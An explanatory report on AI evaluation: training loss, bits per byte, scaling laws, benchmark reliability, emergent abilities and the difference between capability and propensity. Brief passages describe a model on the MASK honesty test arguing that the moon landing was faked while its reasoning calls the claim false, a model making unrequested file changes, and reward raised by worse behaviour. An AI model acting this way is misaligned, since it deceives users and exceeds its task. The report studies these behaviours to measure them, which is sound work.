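# What benchmarks, training losses and qualitative evaluations reveal about AI capabilities and behaviour

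## Loss, benchmark scores and expert assessment: the basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with a browser, a command line or other software. A model's abilities come from training, not from code that programmers write line by line, so the developer has to find out afterwards what the model can do. Torchbearer Community, a group that prepares members of the public to talk to politicians about AI safety, gives this as the reason for testing models.

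Claims about a model are based on three kinds of evidence. Training loss measures how well the model predicted text during training. Benchmark scores measure how well it does on a fixed set of tasks. Qualitative evaluation relies on the judgement of people who examine or work with the model and report mainly in words.

### How a model comes about

Training starts with a large amount of text and a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). It then receives a penalty, which is larger if it gave a lower probability to the word that came next. An algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the penalty would have been smaller, then moves on to more text. This phase is called pretraining,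 and the average penalty is the training loss. Developers usually hold some text back and measure the loss on that as well. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces this split between training data and test data to a convention that AI research adopted in the late 1980s.

A pretrained model continues text, which limits its usefulness. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the internet. Post-training turns the model into an assistant or an agent. Part of post-training is further prediction, on examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a judge gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Like the loss, the reward is a training signal, but it measures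 success at whatever the task's designers chose to reward and does not directly measure how well the model predicts text.

Even when a model is using a computer, it only takes in text or images and puts out text. In a test, the software around the model is called the harness. It gives the model instructions, passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results, shortens the record of earlier steps when a task runs long, and stops the run when the time or budget runs out.

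The loss is a by-product of pretraining and is available at every step. Developers get benchmark scores by testing the finished model and snapshots saved along the way, each inside some harness. Expert assessment mostly comes late, when there is a model worth a week of a specialist's time, and it continues after release. The pretraining loss therefore describes a model that the public never uses, because post-training and the harness both come afterwards.

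### What each kind of evidence consists of

A loss summarises the probabilities a model assigns, either as one number for a given text or as a curve that falls as training proceeds. The developer gets it without extra work. Outsiders usually don't have it, because developers seldom publish the loss of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. If a developer has released the weights, anyone with enough hardware can compute the loss on any text they choose.

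In a benchmark the observer sees answers or finished pieces of work, and a scoring rule turns each into a mark. Torchbearer Community lists the usual ways of grading: an answer key, a program that checks whether the output works, or, for open-ended tasks, a second AI model that acts as judge. The result is most often a percentage. Anyone with access to the model can run a public benchmark, and Kearns counts this among its main virtues, because strangers can check each other's numbers. (Some benchmarks keep their questions private so that no model can train on them. Then only the owner can run them.)

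Qualitative evaluation is the loosest category. It includes a virologist spending days trying to get dangerous help from a model, a red team looking for ways around its safeguards, and an engineer's opinion after a month of working with it. The observer describes whatever the model does, sometimes adding a rating. Kearns calls the casual version, in which someone asks a model a few questions and forms an impression, neither very scalable nor scientific. That criticism seems fair for a ten-minute chat but would be harsh on structured work by specialists, who can follow up an odd answer and notice a kind of failure that no test designer thought to score.

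These kinds of evidence reach the public unevenly. In September 2026 the company Anthropic released the model Claude Mythos 5.1 with a *System Card* (2026), a test report of more than 200 pages. Benchmark scores fill a long chapter. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks for an agent with a command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights and stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Anthropic also names the harness and the number of trials. The card includes expert findings too, among them ratings by specialists in biology and chemistry of how much the model helped them. It gives no pretraining loss. The section on training covers the sources of the data and the aims of post-training, and the contents list has no entry for loss.

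The expert findings in the card depend heavily on who was given access. METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It ran a few tests of its own, but based its assessment mainly on its background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of staff. Torchbearer Community complains that outside evaluators rely on AI companies for access and timing, as METR did here. Outsiders also can't repeat the interview the way they can rerun a public benchmark.

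### Capability and propensity

Suppose a model can write a convincing false alibi for a murderer in a detective story, but nearly always answers truthfully when a user asks whether it has finished its work. This model has the capability to deceive but a low propensity to do so. Testers need both kinds of evidence, because they would call the model dangerous if they looked only at its alibis and honest if they looked only at its work reports.

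Capability is what a model can do when people prompt and equip it well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a stricter definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", though it is unclear what trying amounts to in a language model. The paper also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. Repeated success shows that the capability is there, but failure may mean that it is missing, or that the prompt was poor, a tool was lacking or the model refused. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation, and a low score after weak elicitation is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

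Propensity is what a model tends to do in given circumstances, as distinct from what it is able to do. A propensity test does not seek the model's best performance, and the circumstances are part of the measurement. MASK, a test of honesty that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1, first establishes what the model states as its belief, then applies pressure through a user's message or the operator's standing instructions, and counts how often the model contradicts itself. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. For example, it would argue on instruction that the moon landing was a fake while identifying the claim as false in its written reasoning. Earlier models could surely have written the same essay, but they were less ready to do so under that sort of instruction. A rate measured with MASK may not hold in conversations without such pressure.

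Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that capability and propensity also differ in mathematical shape. For a capability they take a standard curve from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time, and more ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can hurt as well as too little, so they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

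P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper edges of the band that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. A further adjustment steepens the curve for narrow bands and keeps success near one half at the edges. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless chooser takes the chance of $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10, so both miss the best bet, the 50% chance of $30. If u goes to infinity, the falling curve drops out and leaves the capability formula, so capability is the special case in which θ can never be too high.

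To test the idea, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions easy enough that lack of ability would not affect the answers. They then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to make claims about things one does not know. The strength of a tendency, estimated on one benchmark, predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that propensity can be measured and that predictions are less accurate without it. It is weaker evidence about deception or sabotage, because the traits were mild and the experimenters induced the tendencies themselves rather than finding ones that training had produced. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), adds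 traits from psychological research on AI and again uses instructions to shift models along each scale.

The formula also doesn't measure what people worried about safety usually ask about. It gives the chance that a model succeeds at a task, but if a model can lie well, they most need to know how often it lies, including when lying would succeed.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if a repeat gives the same result. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of office, shopping and data work. The model passed 73.1% of the tasks every time and 81.5% at least once, which leaves about nine tasks that went both ways. For Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, the figures were 73.1% and 87.0%. On the average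 of all runs Opus 5 comes out ahead, 80.6% to 77.8%, yet the two models have equally many tasks that they never fail. The whole lead lies in tasks that a model solves on some days only. (Part of it is not even that: safety software cut off four of Fable 5.1's 324 runs, and these counted as failures.)

Human judges vary too. Three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to help from a knowledgeable expert. The third gave it 0, meaning it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. They may have interpreted the scale differently, asked for different things, or received better or worse answers by chance, and three raters are too few to tell which.

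Loss is very reliable, since the same weights give practically the same loss on the same text each time. But a reliable measure is of little use if it doesn't measure what we want to know.

The other requirement is validity, which means that a measure captures what people take it to capture. Researchers speak of construct validity when that thing is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly. Kearns argues that users and policymakers care much less about how a system does on a particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics, because that decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. If a model had memorised the answers, it would get the same high score every time, so the measure would be perfectly reliable but have no validity.

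A score can also be valid for one claim and misleading for another. FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 programming tasks, fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even when the change is correct or helpful. When Anthropic let Fable 5.1 work at higher effort, its solutions met the criteria for correctness more often, but its overall score fell because it made more small changes nobody had asked for. The lower score may be accurate as a measure of whether a maintainer could accept the work untouched, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the model can solve the problem, because it fell while correctness improved.

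### Rank order and intervals

Some measures only rank models, as finishing positions rank runners in a race. Others also give meaningful differences between models, as finishing times do for runners, since a two-second gap is the same amount of time wherever it falls.

Many AI scores are more reliable as rankings than as absolute measurements. DRACO, a benchmark of research questions, uses an AI judge, and Anthropic notes that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. The size of one system's lead over another may also change. In Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, one AI model probes another in some 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scores the transcripts. The level of these scores depends partly on which scenarios are included, so Anthropic treats them as useful mainly for comparing models.

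Equal gains in a percentage score can also reflect unequal gains in ability. A rise from 40% to 50% adds as many solved tasks as a rise from 85% to 95%, but the gains in ability differ if the last tasks are much harder than the middle ones, or if some of them contain errors and have no right answer. The steps between expert ratings are even less well defined. On the scale that the chemists used, 2 stands for help that saves an expert meaningful time, 3 for advice like a specialist's and 4 for rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert, and nothing guarantees that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4. For the biologists' ratings on this scale, Anthropic reports the median, which depends only on the order of the ratings, whereas a mean would treat the steps as equal.

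Elo ratings, which come from chess, are a scale with meaningful intervals. They turn the results of many head-to-head comparisons into points, and a gap in points corresponds to an expected share of wins. On GDPval-AA v2, where judges compare two models' professional work without seeing which model produced it, Fable 5.1 has 1853 points, Opus 5 has 1824 and the older Fable 5 has 1723. By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5.1 should win about 54% of comparisons with Opus 5 and about 68% with Fable 5. The item response curve for capability works similarly, since each additional unit of θ multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

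Loss also has well-defined intervals. A fall of a given size always means the same proportional gain in the probability that the model gives, on average, to each next piece of text, whether early or late in training. It does not necessarily mean the same gain in anything a user would notice.

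## What training loss measures

### Bits, tokens and bytes

The loss of a language model is a cross-entropy: the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of n tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ it is

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token number i given all the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. Many research papers use natural logarithms, which give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

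If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3 bits. They add up to 6 bits, which matches the probability the model gave the whole text, 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, or 2⁻⁶. The loss is the average, 2 bits per token. Researchers often report the perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. Here it is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

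The trouble with an average per token is that developers cut text into tokens in different ways, using a program called a tokenizer. Suppose another tokenizer cuts the same text into four tokens and the total stays at 6 bits. The loss falls to 1.5 bits per token and the perplexity to about 2.8, though nothing has improved. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte. If the text is 12 bytes long, both models get 0.5 bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from a loss in nats:

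bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × L / ln 2

Bits per byte gives equal scores to equal predictions, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that it still favours some tokenizers. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens needs log₂ V bits for each token. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but splits the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. Such models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text and about 117,000 on Russian. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have all three desirable properties: only the true probabilities score best, equal predictions score equally, and all untrained models tie.

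Schaeffer and Koyejo's analysis of multiple-choice questions helps show what the loss counts. The loss on a correct answer has two parts, one for answering with any of the listed options and one for choosing the right option among them. For an untrained model, the loss on correct answers in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, averages about 135 bits, with 95.5 from the first part and only 40 from the second. A multiple-choice score depends only on the second part. When Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 49 trained models with different tokenizers, most of the variation in loss came from the first part. This helps explain why bits per byte tracked benchmark results only weakly across tokenizers.

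### Loss on which text?

The loss depends on the text as well as the model. Validation loss is the loss on text that the developer has held back from training. If each training passage appears only once, the training loss is close to the validation loss, because the developer computes the loss on each passage before the model has learned from it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) relied on this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* when they used training loss to estimate the loss on new text.

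When a model trains on the same text repeatedly, its training loss can fall while its loss on held-out text rises, because it can memorise the training text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. Repetition lowered the held-out loss at first, but too many passes raised it. Making the model bigger had a similar effect, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team prevented this by penalising large parameter values about 30 times more heavily than is standard. The difference between training loss and held-out loss is likely to matter more in future, because developers' computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text.

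Losses on different texts are not comparable, even for one model. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their model Chinchilla on 19 parts of a public collection called the Pile. Its loss was 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub, 0.476 on legal documents, 1.026 on chat logs and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. This does not mean that Chinchilla was three times better at programming than at mathematics, because code is full of set phrases and repeated names, whereas the digits of a sum are hard to guess without working it out. Gopher, an older and larger model, had a higher loss than Chinchilla on all 19 parts, yet its loss of 0.377 on code was lower than Chinchilla's on anything except code. Comparing Gopher on code with Chinchilla on legal documents would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

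Comparing languages raises a similar problem. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that the same content can take up different numbers of bytes in different scripts. Russian letters normally take two bytes each and Hindi letters three, so dividing loss by bytes can make a model look better at these languages than it is. Even within one collection, an average gives most weight to whatever is common. *Paloma* (2023), a set of texts for comparing models, therefore also offers a measure that averages loss separately over the occurrences of each vocabulary item.

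Comparisons of loss are safest when the models share their training data and are tested on the same text. In that setting, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss on text unlike the training data fell in step with loss on text like it, but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount.

### Scaling laws

Developers care about loss largely because it is predictable. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law: each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied it by about 0.95, provided that data and computing power were not holding the model back. Their simplest formulas would reach zero for an infinitely large model, which they knew to be impossible. The form in common use today comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

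L(p, d) = e + z/pⁱ + h/dᵏ

Here p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. The constants z and h set how much loss is due to the model's limited size and to its limited training, and the exponents i and k set how fast those losses shrink as p and d grow. The constant e is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model with unlimited data would have. Researchers estimate all five constants by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

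Some of the loss is irreducible because the preceding text does not fully determine what comes next. Many words could follow "I purchased a", for example, and the best any predictor can do is give each its true probability. Its average loss would then equal the entropy of the text, which is greater than zero.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated e at 1.69, z at 406.4, h at 410.7, i at 0.34 and k at 0.28. With these values, the formula gives Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 nats. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of compute but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93 nats. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The gap of about 0.06 nats means that Chinchilla should give each next token a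 probability roughly 6% higher on average. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU.

The irreducible loss is extrapolated far beyond any run, so it is much less certain than the measured losses. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimates it at 1.35 on a different collection of text, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.6. The training method also affects such limits, so a new method may go below the limit fitted for an older one. For their 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues estimated that an ever larger single model would approach a loss of 3.43, while averaging the predictions of ever more small models would approach 3.34, or 3.27 with better settings. These limits include the extra loss from having so little data, so they are not estimates of the entropy of English.

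These laws have also needed correction, which is a reason to use them with care. For ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times more data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. They disagreed partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used losses from partway through long runs to stand in for the final losses of shorter ones. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the end of a run, so the loss partway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later found errors in one of the fits by Hoffmann and colleagues. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, and rounding of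 the published constants biased its predictions, so the losses worked out above for Gopher and Chinchilla are only approximate. The advice to increase model size and data equally still held, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it again.

Poor tuning is one recent explanation for why small experiments so often mislead. Developers choose settings such as the learning rate before training, and a bad choice raises the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, and with 64 a law appeared but gave poor predictions. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models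 were the most sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If one small model design has a lower reported loss than another, the difference may therefore come from how thoroughly each was tuned.

### Smooth curves and sudden learning

A scaling law describes the average loss over millions of tokens, which can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of how this could happen. In this theory, prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some help predict many tokens and others very few. The more often a skill is useful, the more it reduces the loss, so a model should learn skills in order of how often they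 are useful.

Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant, and that having it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. After n skills, the remaining excess loss comes from all the rarer skills that the model still lacks. Adding up their shares gives approximately

L = a + c · n^−α

where c is a constant. This is a power law, although every step in it is a jump. If the number of skills a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, loss also follows a power law in model size.

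Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some common and some rare. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits of a string was odd or even. On any one subtask the loss stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all of them fell smoothly. When they tested models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of real language, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a certain size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes, as it would if several skills contributed to the same prediction. Tokens with almost no loss were by far the most common, so the average depended mainly on a minority of hard ones.

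The assumption that skills are independent is probably the theory's weakest part. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory leaves out how skills build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists other explanations for the order of learning, including that broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Frequency may still be an important part of the explanation.

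*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports the more general point about averages. The researchers followed individual tokens of held-out text through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed high, dropped within a short stretch and levelled off, and the drop came at a similar time when they repeated the run from a different random start. Many tokens dropped early and progressively fewer later. Using only the timing of the drops and one typical shape for all of them, the researchers could reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve. When they gave more weight to passages whose tokens were due to be learned next, the validation loss fell 11% faster. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because they used the timing to change the outcome. A single drop per token seems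 to conflict with the finding that most tokens improve at several sizes. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since Wang and colleagues fitted only one drop to each token, which picks out the largest and smooths over the rest.

A sudden drop in loss on a token is still not the same as a skill. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to get closer to skills by tracking the loss on each example separately and measuring how much of each change came from the parameters moving in a particular direction. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. The researchers found the skill of carrying a one to the next column only after they also split the loss by direction.

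A model can learn a skill with almost no change in its average training loss. If the skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 10 bits to 1, the average falls by 0.00009 bits. No one would notice that drop on a loss curve, even if a safety tester would badly want to know about the skill.

### People are worse at predicting text

What loss would a person get, and is a model with a lower loss more intelligent? *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which 60 people read passages from the web and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, a leading model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters also beat every player. Practice did not help much, as seven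 people made over 500 guesses each and their scores stayed between 26% and 32%.

Unfamiliar tokens may explain part of the gap, because it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. The guessing game also differs from training loss, which depends on the probability given to the real token. Since nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, another game showed people two candidates and asked how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used the answers to estimate human perplexity, which was worse than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The exact figure is doubtful, because players could choose from only 11 levels of confidence and some found the scoring confusing. The finding that people did worse than small models seems fairly safe, though, because they also did worse at plain guessing.

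Yet people in 2022 wrote far more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones, and clues that improve those probabilities may not affect whether text makes sense. Broad knowledge also greatly improves prediction. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example of a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace. Many readers do not know that it was Tupelo, but a model trained on trillions of words can probably predict the name. Models can also recall the exact wording of a passage from many pages earlier. In studies of reading speed, models at first became more like human readers as their predictions improved, but from about 2022 further improvement made them less so.

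So a model can have a lower loss than people without being better at thinking. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that a model can be an excellent predictor and still plan badly. Human loss therefore can't be used to mark the point at which a model becomes as capable as a person. This is no reason to belittle models, since current ones do many things that GPT-2 could not.

### Why reward is a different measure

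Post-training further weakens the link between loss and usefulness. When developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, they still compute cross-entropy, but on different text, and often only on the answers, not the users' questions. A fine-tuning loss of 0.8 after a pretraining loss of 1.9 doesn't mean that the model has improved by more than half, because polite answers in a standard format may just be easier to predict than web text. The model's loss on web text may well have risen, since it has learned to write like an assistant and most of the web isn't written that way.

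Reinforcement learning drops the fixed text altogether and raises the average score of the model's own attempts:

average reward = (1/m) · Σ R(xⱼ, yⱼ)

where m is the number of attempts, xⱼ is a task, yⱼ is the model's attempt at it, and R is the scoring rule. Cross-entropy depends on the probability that the model gives to something another person wrote, while reward depends on the quality, by the rule R, of what the model writes itself.

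Loss on human solutions and reward in reinforcement learning can rise together. Suppose people begin a correct solution with one of four words, equally often, and a model gives each a probability of 1/4, so its average loss on that word is 2 bits. Reinforcement learning may then raise the probability of one opening to 97%, leaving 1% for each of the others. The average loss on the first word of human solutions rises to about 5 bits, though the model's own solutions are as good as before. If the model also makes fewer mistakes later in its solutions, its reward goes up.

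Unlike loss measured in bits, reward has no standard unit across projects. A developer can award 1 point for a success or 100, and subtract points for length. An average of 0.9 on school arithmetic may take less ability than 0.3 on research problems, and the same model can score either figure depending on the tasks. Rewards are comparable only when the tasks, the scoring rule, and the limits on tools and time are the same. Even a rising curve from a single run is hard to interpret if the developer changed the mix of tasks along the way, and a model may also raise its reward by behaving worse. For a fair comparison, the developer can stop training and run each version of the model on the same held-out tasks, which makes the average reward a benchmark score.

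## Experiments on whether loss predicts abilities

Scaling laws let developers forecast a large model's loss from small models. But developers mostly want to know how well the large model will answer exam questions or write code. That requires a second forecast, from loss to task performance, which has proved much harder.

### Forecasting in two steps

The usual method is to predict the loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and then to predict the benchmark score from the loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, applied it to eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured loss on the benchmark itself, as the number of bits per byte that a model needs for the text of the correct answer once it has seen the question. To predict this loss they used the same formula as Hoffmann and colleagues,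 with separate constants for each benchmark. To get from loss to accuracy they used an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L is the loss on correct answers, and a, b, k and L₀ are constants fitted to the small models, with signs that make accuracy rise as loss falls. The curve is flat at both ends because a weak model does no better than guessing and a strong one can't exceed 100% accuracy.

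Bhagia and colleagues trained small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each for four lengths of time. They then used these models to forecast the scores of two much larger ones, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. All the small models together used less than 1% of the computing power of the two large ones. The forecasts came within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on MMLU, HellaSwag (predicting how a scene continues), PIQA (practical know-how) and Social IQa (social situations). Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, where they missed by about 17% of the actual score. When the team predicted accuracy directly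 from model size and amount of training data, without first predicting loss, the average error exceeded 30 points.

That is a good result for so little computing power, though the choice of benchmarks helped. Bhagia and colleagues left out BoolQ and WinoGrande because loss and accuracy were noisier on them. Forecasts tended to be worst on benchmarks where a small model's loss fluctuated between the last snapshots of its training.

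Averaging over many tasks smooths out some of this noise. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models and related their average error on tasks to their loss on web text:

error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

The constant ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ set how far and how fast the error drops as the loss L falls. Gadre and colleagues used models that took a twentieth of the computing power to predict the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 17 tasks, and were accurate to within 1 percentage point. Single tasks were harder to predict. They had chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which a model with only 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 points above chance. This favourable selection excluded the tasks on which small models show no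 ability, which had started an argument two years earlier.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack. On some benchmarks, every model below a certain size scored zero or no better than chance, while models above that size did well. If abilities appear this way, we can't use tests on small models to predict what a larger one will be able to do.

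Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of scoring rule. A rule that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, independently of the others, so its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. This is only 0.1% when p is 0.5, which a test of 100 questions would normally record as zero. It rises to about 11% when p is 0.8, 35% at 0.9, 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99. Improving p from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore raises the benchmark score by about 11 percentage points, while the smaller improvement from 0.8 to 0.99 raises it by about 80.

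Either partial credit or a finer measurement would make such progress visible. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) chose the finer measurement because partial credit doesn't measure what people want to know, which is whether a program works. They let a small model attempt the same problem up to 100,000 times, stopped once it had succeeded once or twice, and divided successes by attempts. Models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rose steadily with model size.

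Their formula follows from the ten-token example. If one correct answer is much likelier than any other, and the loss on each of its tokens shrinks towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters N, then multiplying the token probabilities gives

success rate ≈ e^(−c · N^−α)

where c and α are constants. From smaller models, Hu and colleagues predicted how often a model with 2.4 billion parameters would solve a set of programming problems, and the actual rate differed by only 0.05%. On some other tasks, however, success rose faster than the formula allows, although still smoothly. They considered whether the need to get several steps right could explain this and concluded that it could not. So the arithmetic of long answers is probably a large part of the story but not all of it.

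The method of repeated attempts works only on tasks where guessing almost never succeeds. On a test with four options, guessing scores 25%, which hides small improvements. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, included such tests and plotted scores against loss rather than model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested snapshots from training on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes got the same scores when they had the same loss.

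Scores improved from the start on eight of the twelve benchmarks. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems), all models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and none rose clearly above guessing on these four. They suspect that scores on these benchmarks improve later because the questions are harder. Scores rose from the start on RACE, a reading test that has much the same format as MMLU but supplies the passage containing the answer.

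To test the explanation from 2023, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that a model gave to the right option, which can rise by any small amount. This probability also began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain level. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier. But a model that is guessing can improve its Brier score by guessing less confidently, so the early improvement does not necessarily show a gain in knowledge.

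Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models have only when their loss is low enough. This definition is better than one based on size, because a small model with enough training can outperform a large one. However, the loss threshold of 2.2 is specific to their text and tokenizer, so there is no reason to expect the same number in other models.

### Wrong options make scores harder to predict

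A multiple-choice score depends only on how a model chooses among the listed options, so the probabilities of the wrong options matter as well as that of the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is one bit lower, but it gets the question wrong.

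Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of models on 12 benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and the computing power used to train them. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. This fell to 40% when the result was the correct answer's share of the total probability assigned to the listed options. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score did not solve this problem, because it also depends on the wrong options.

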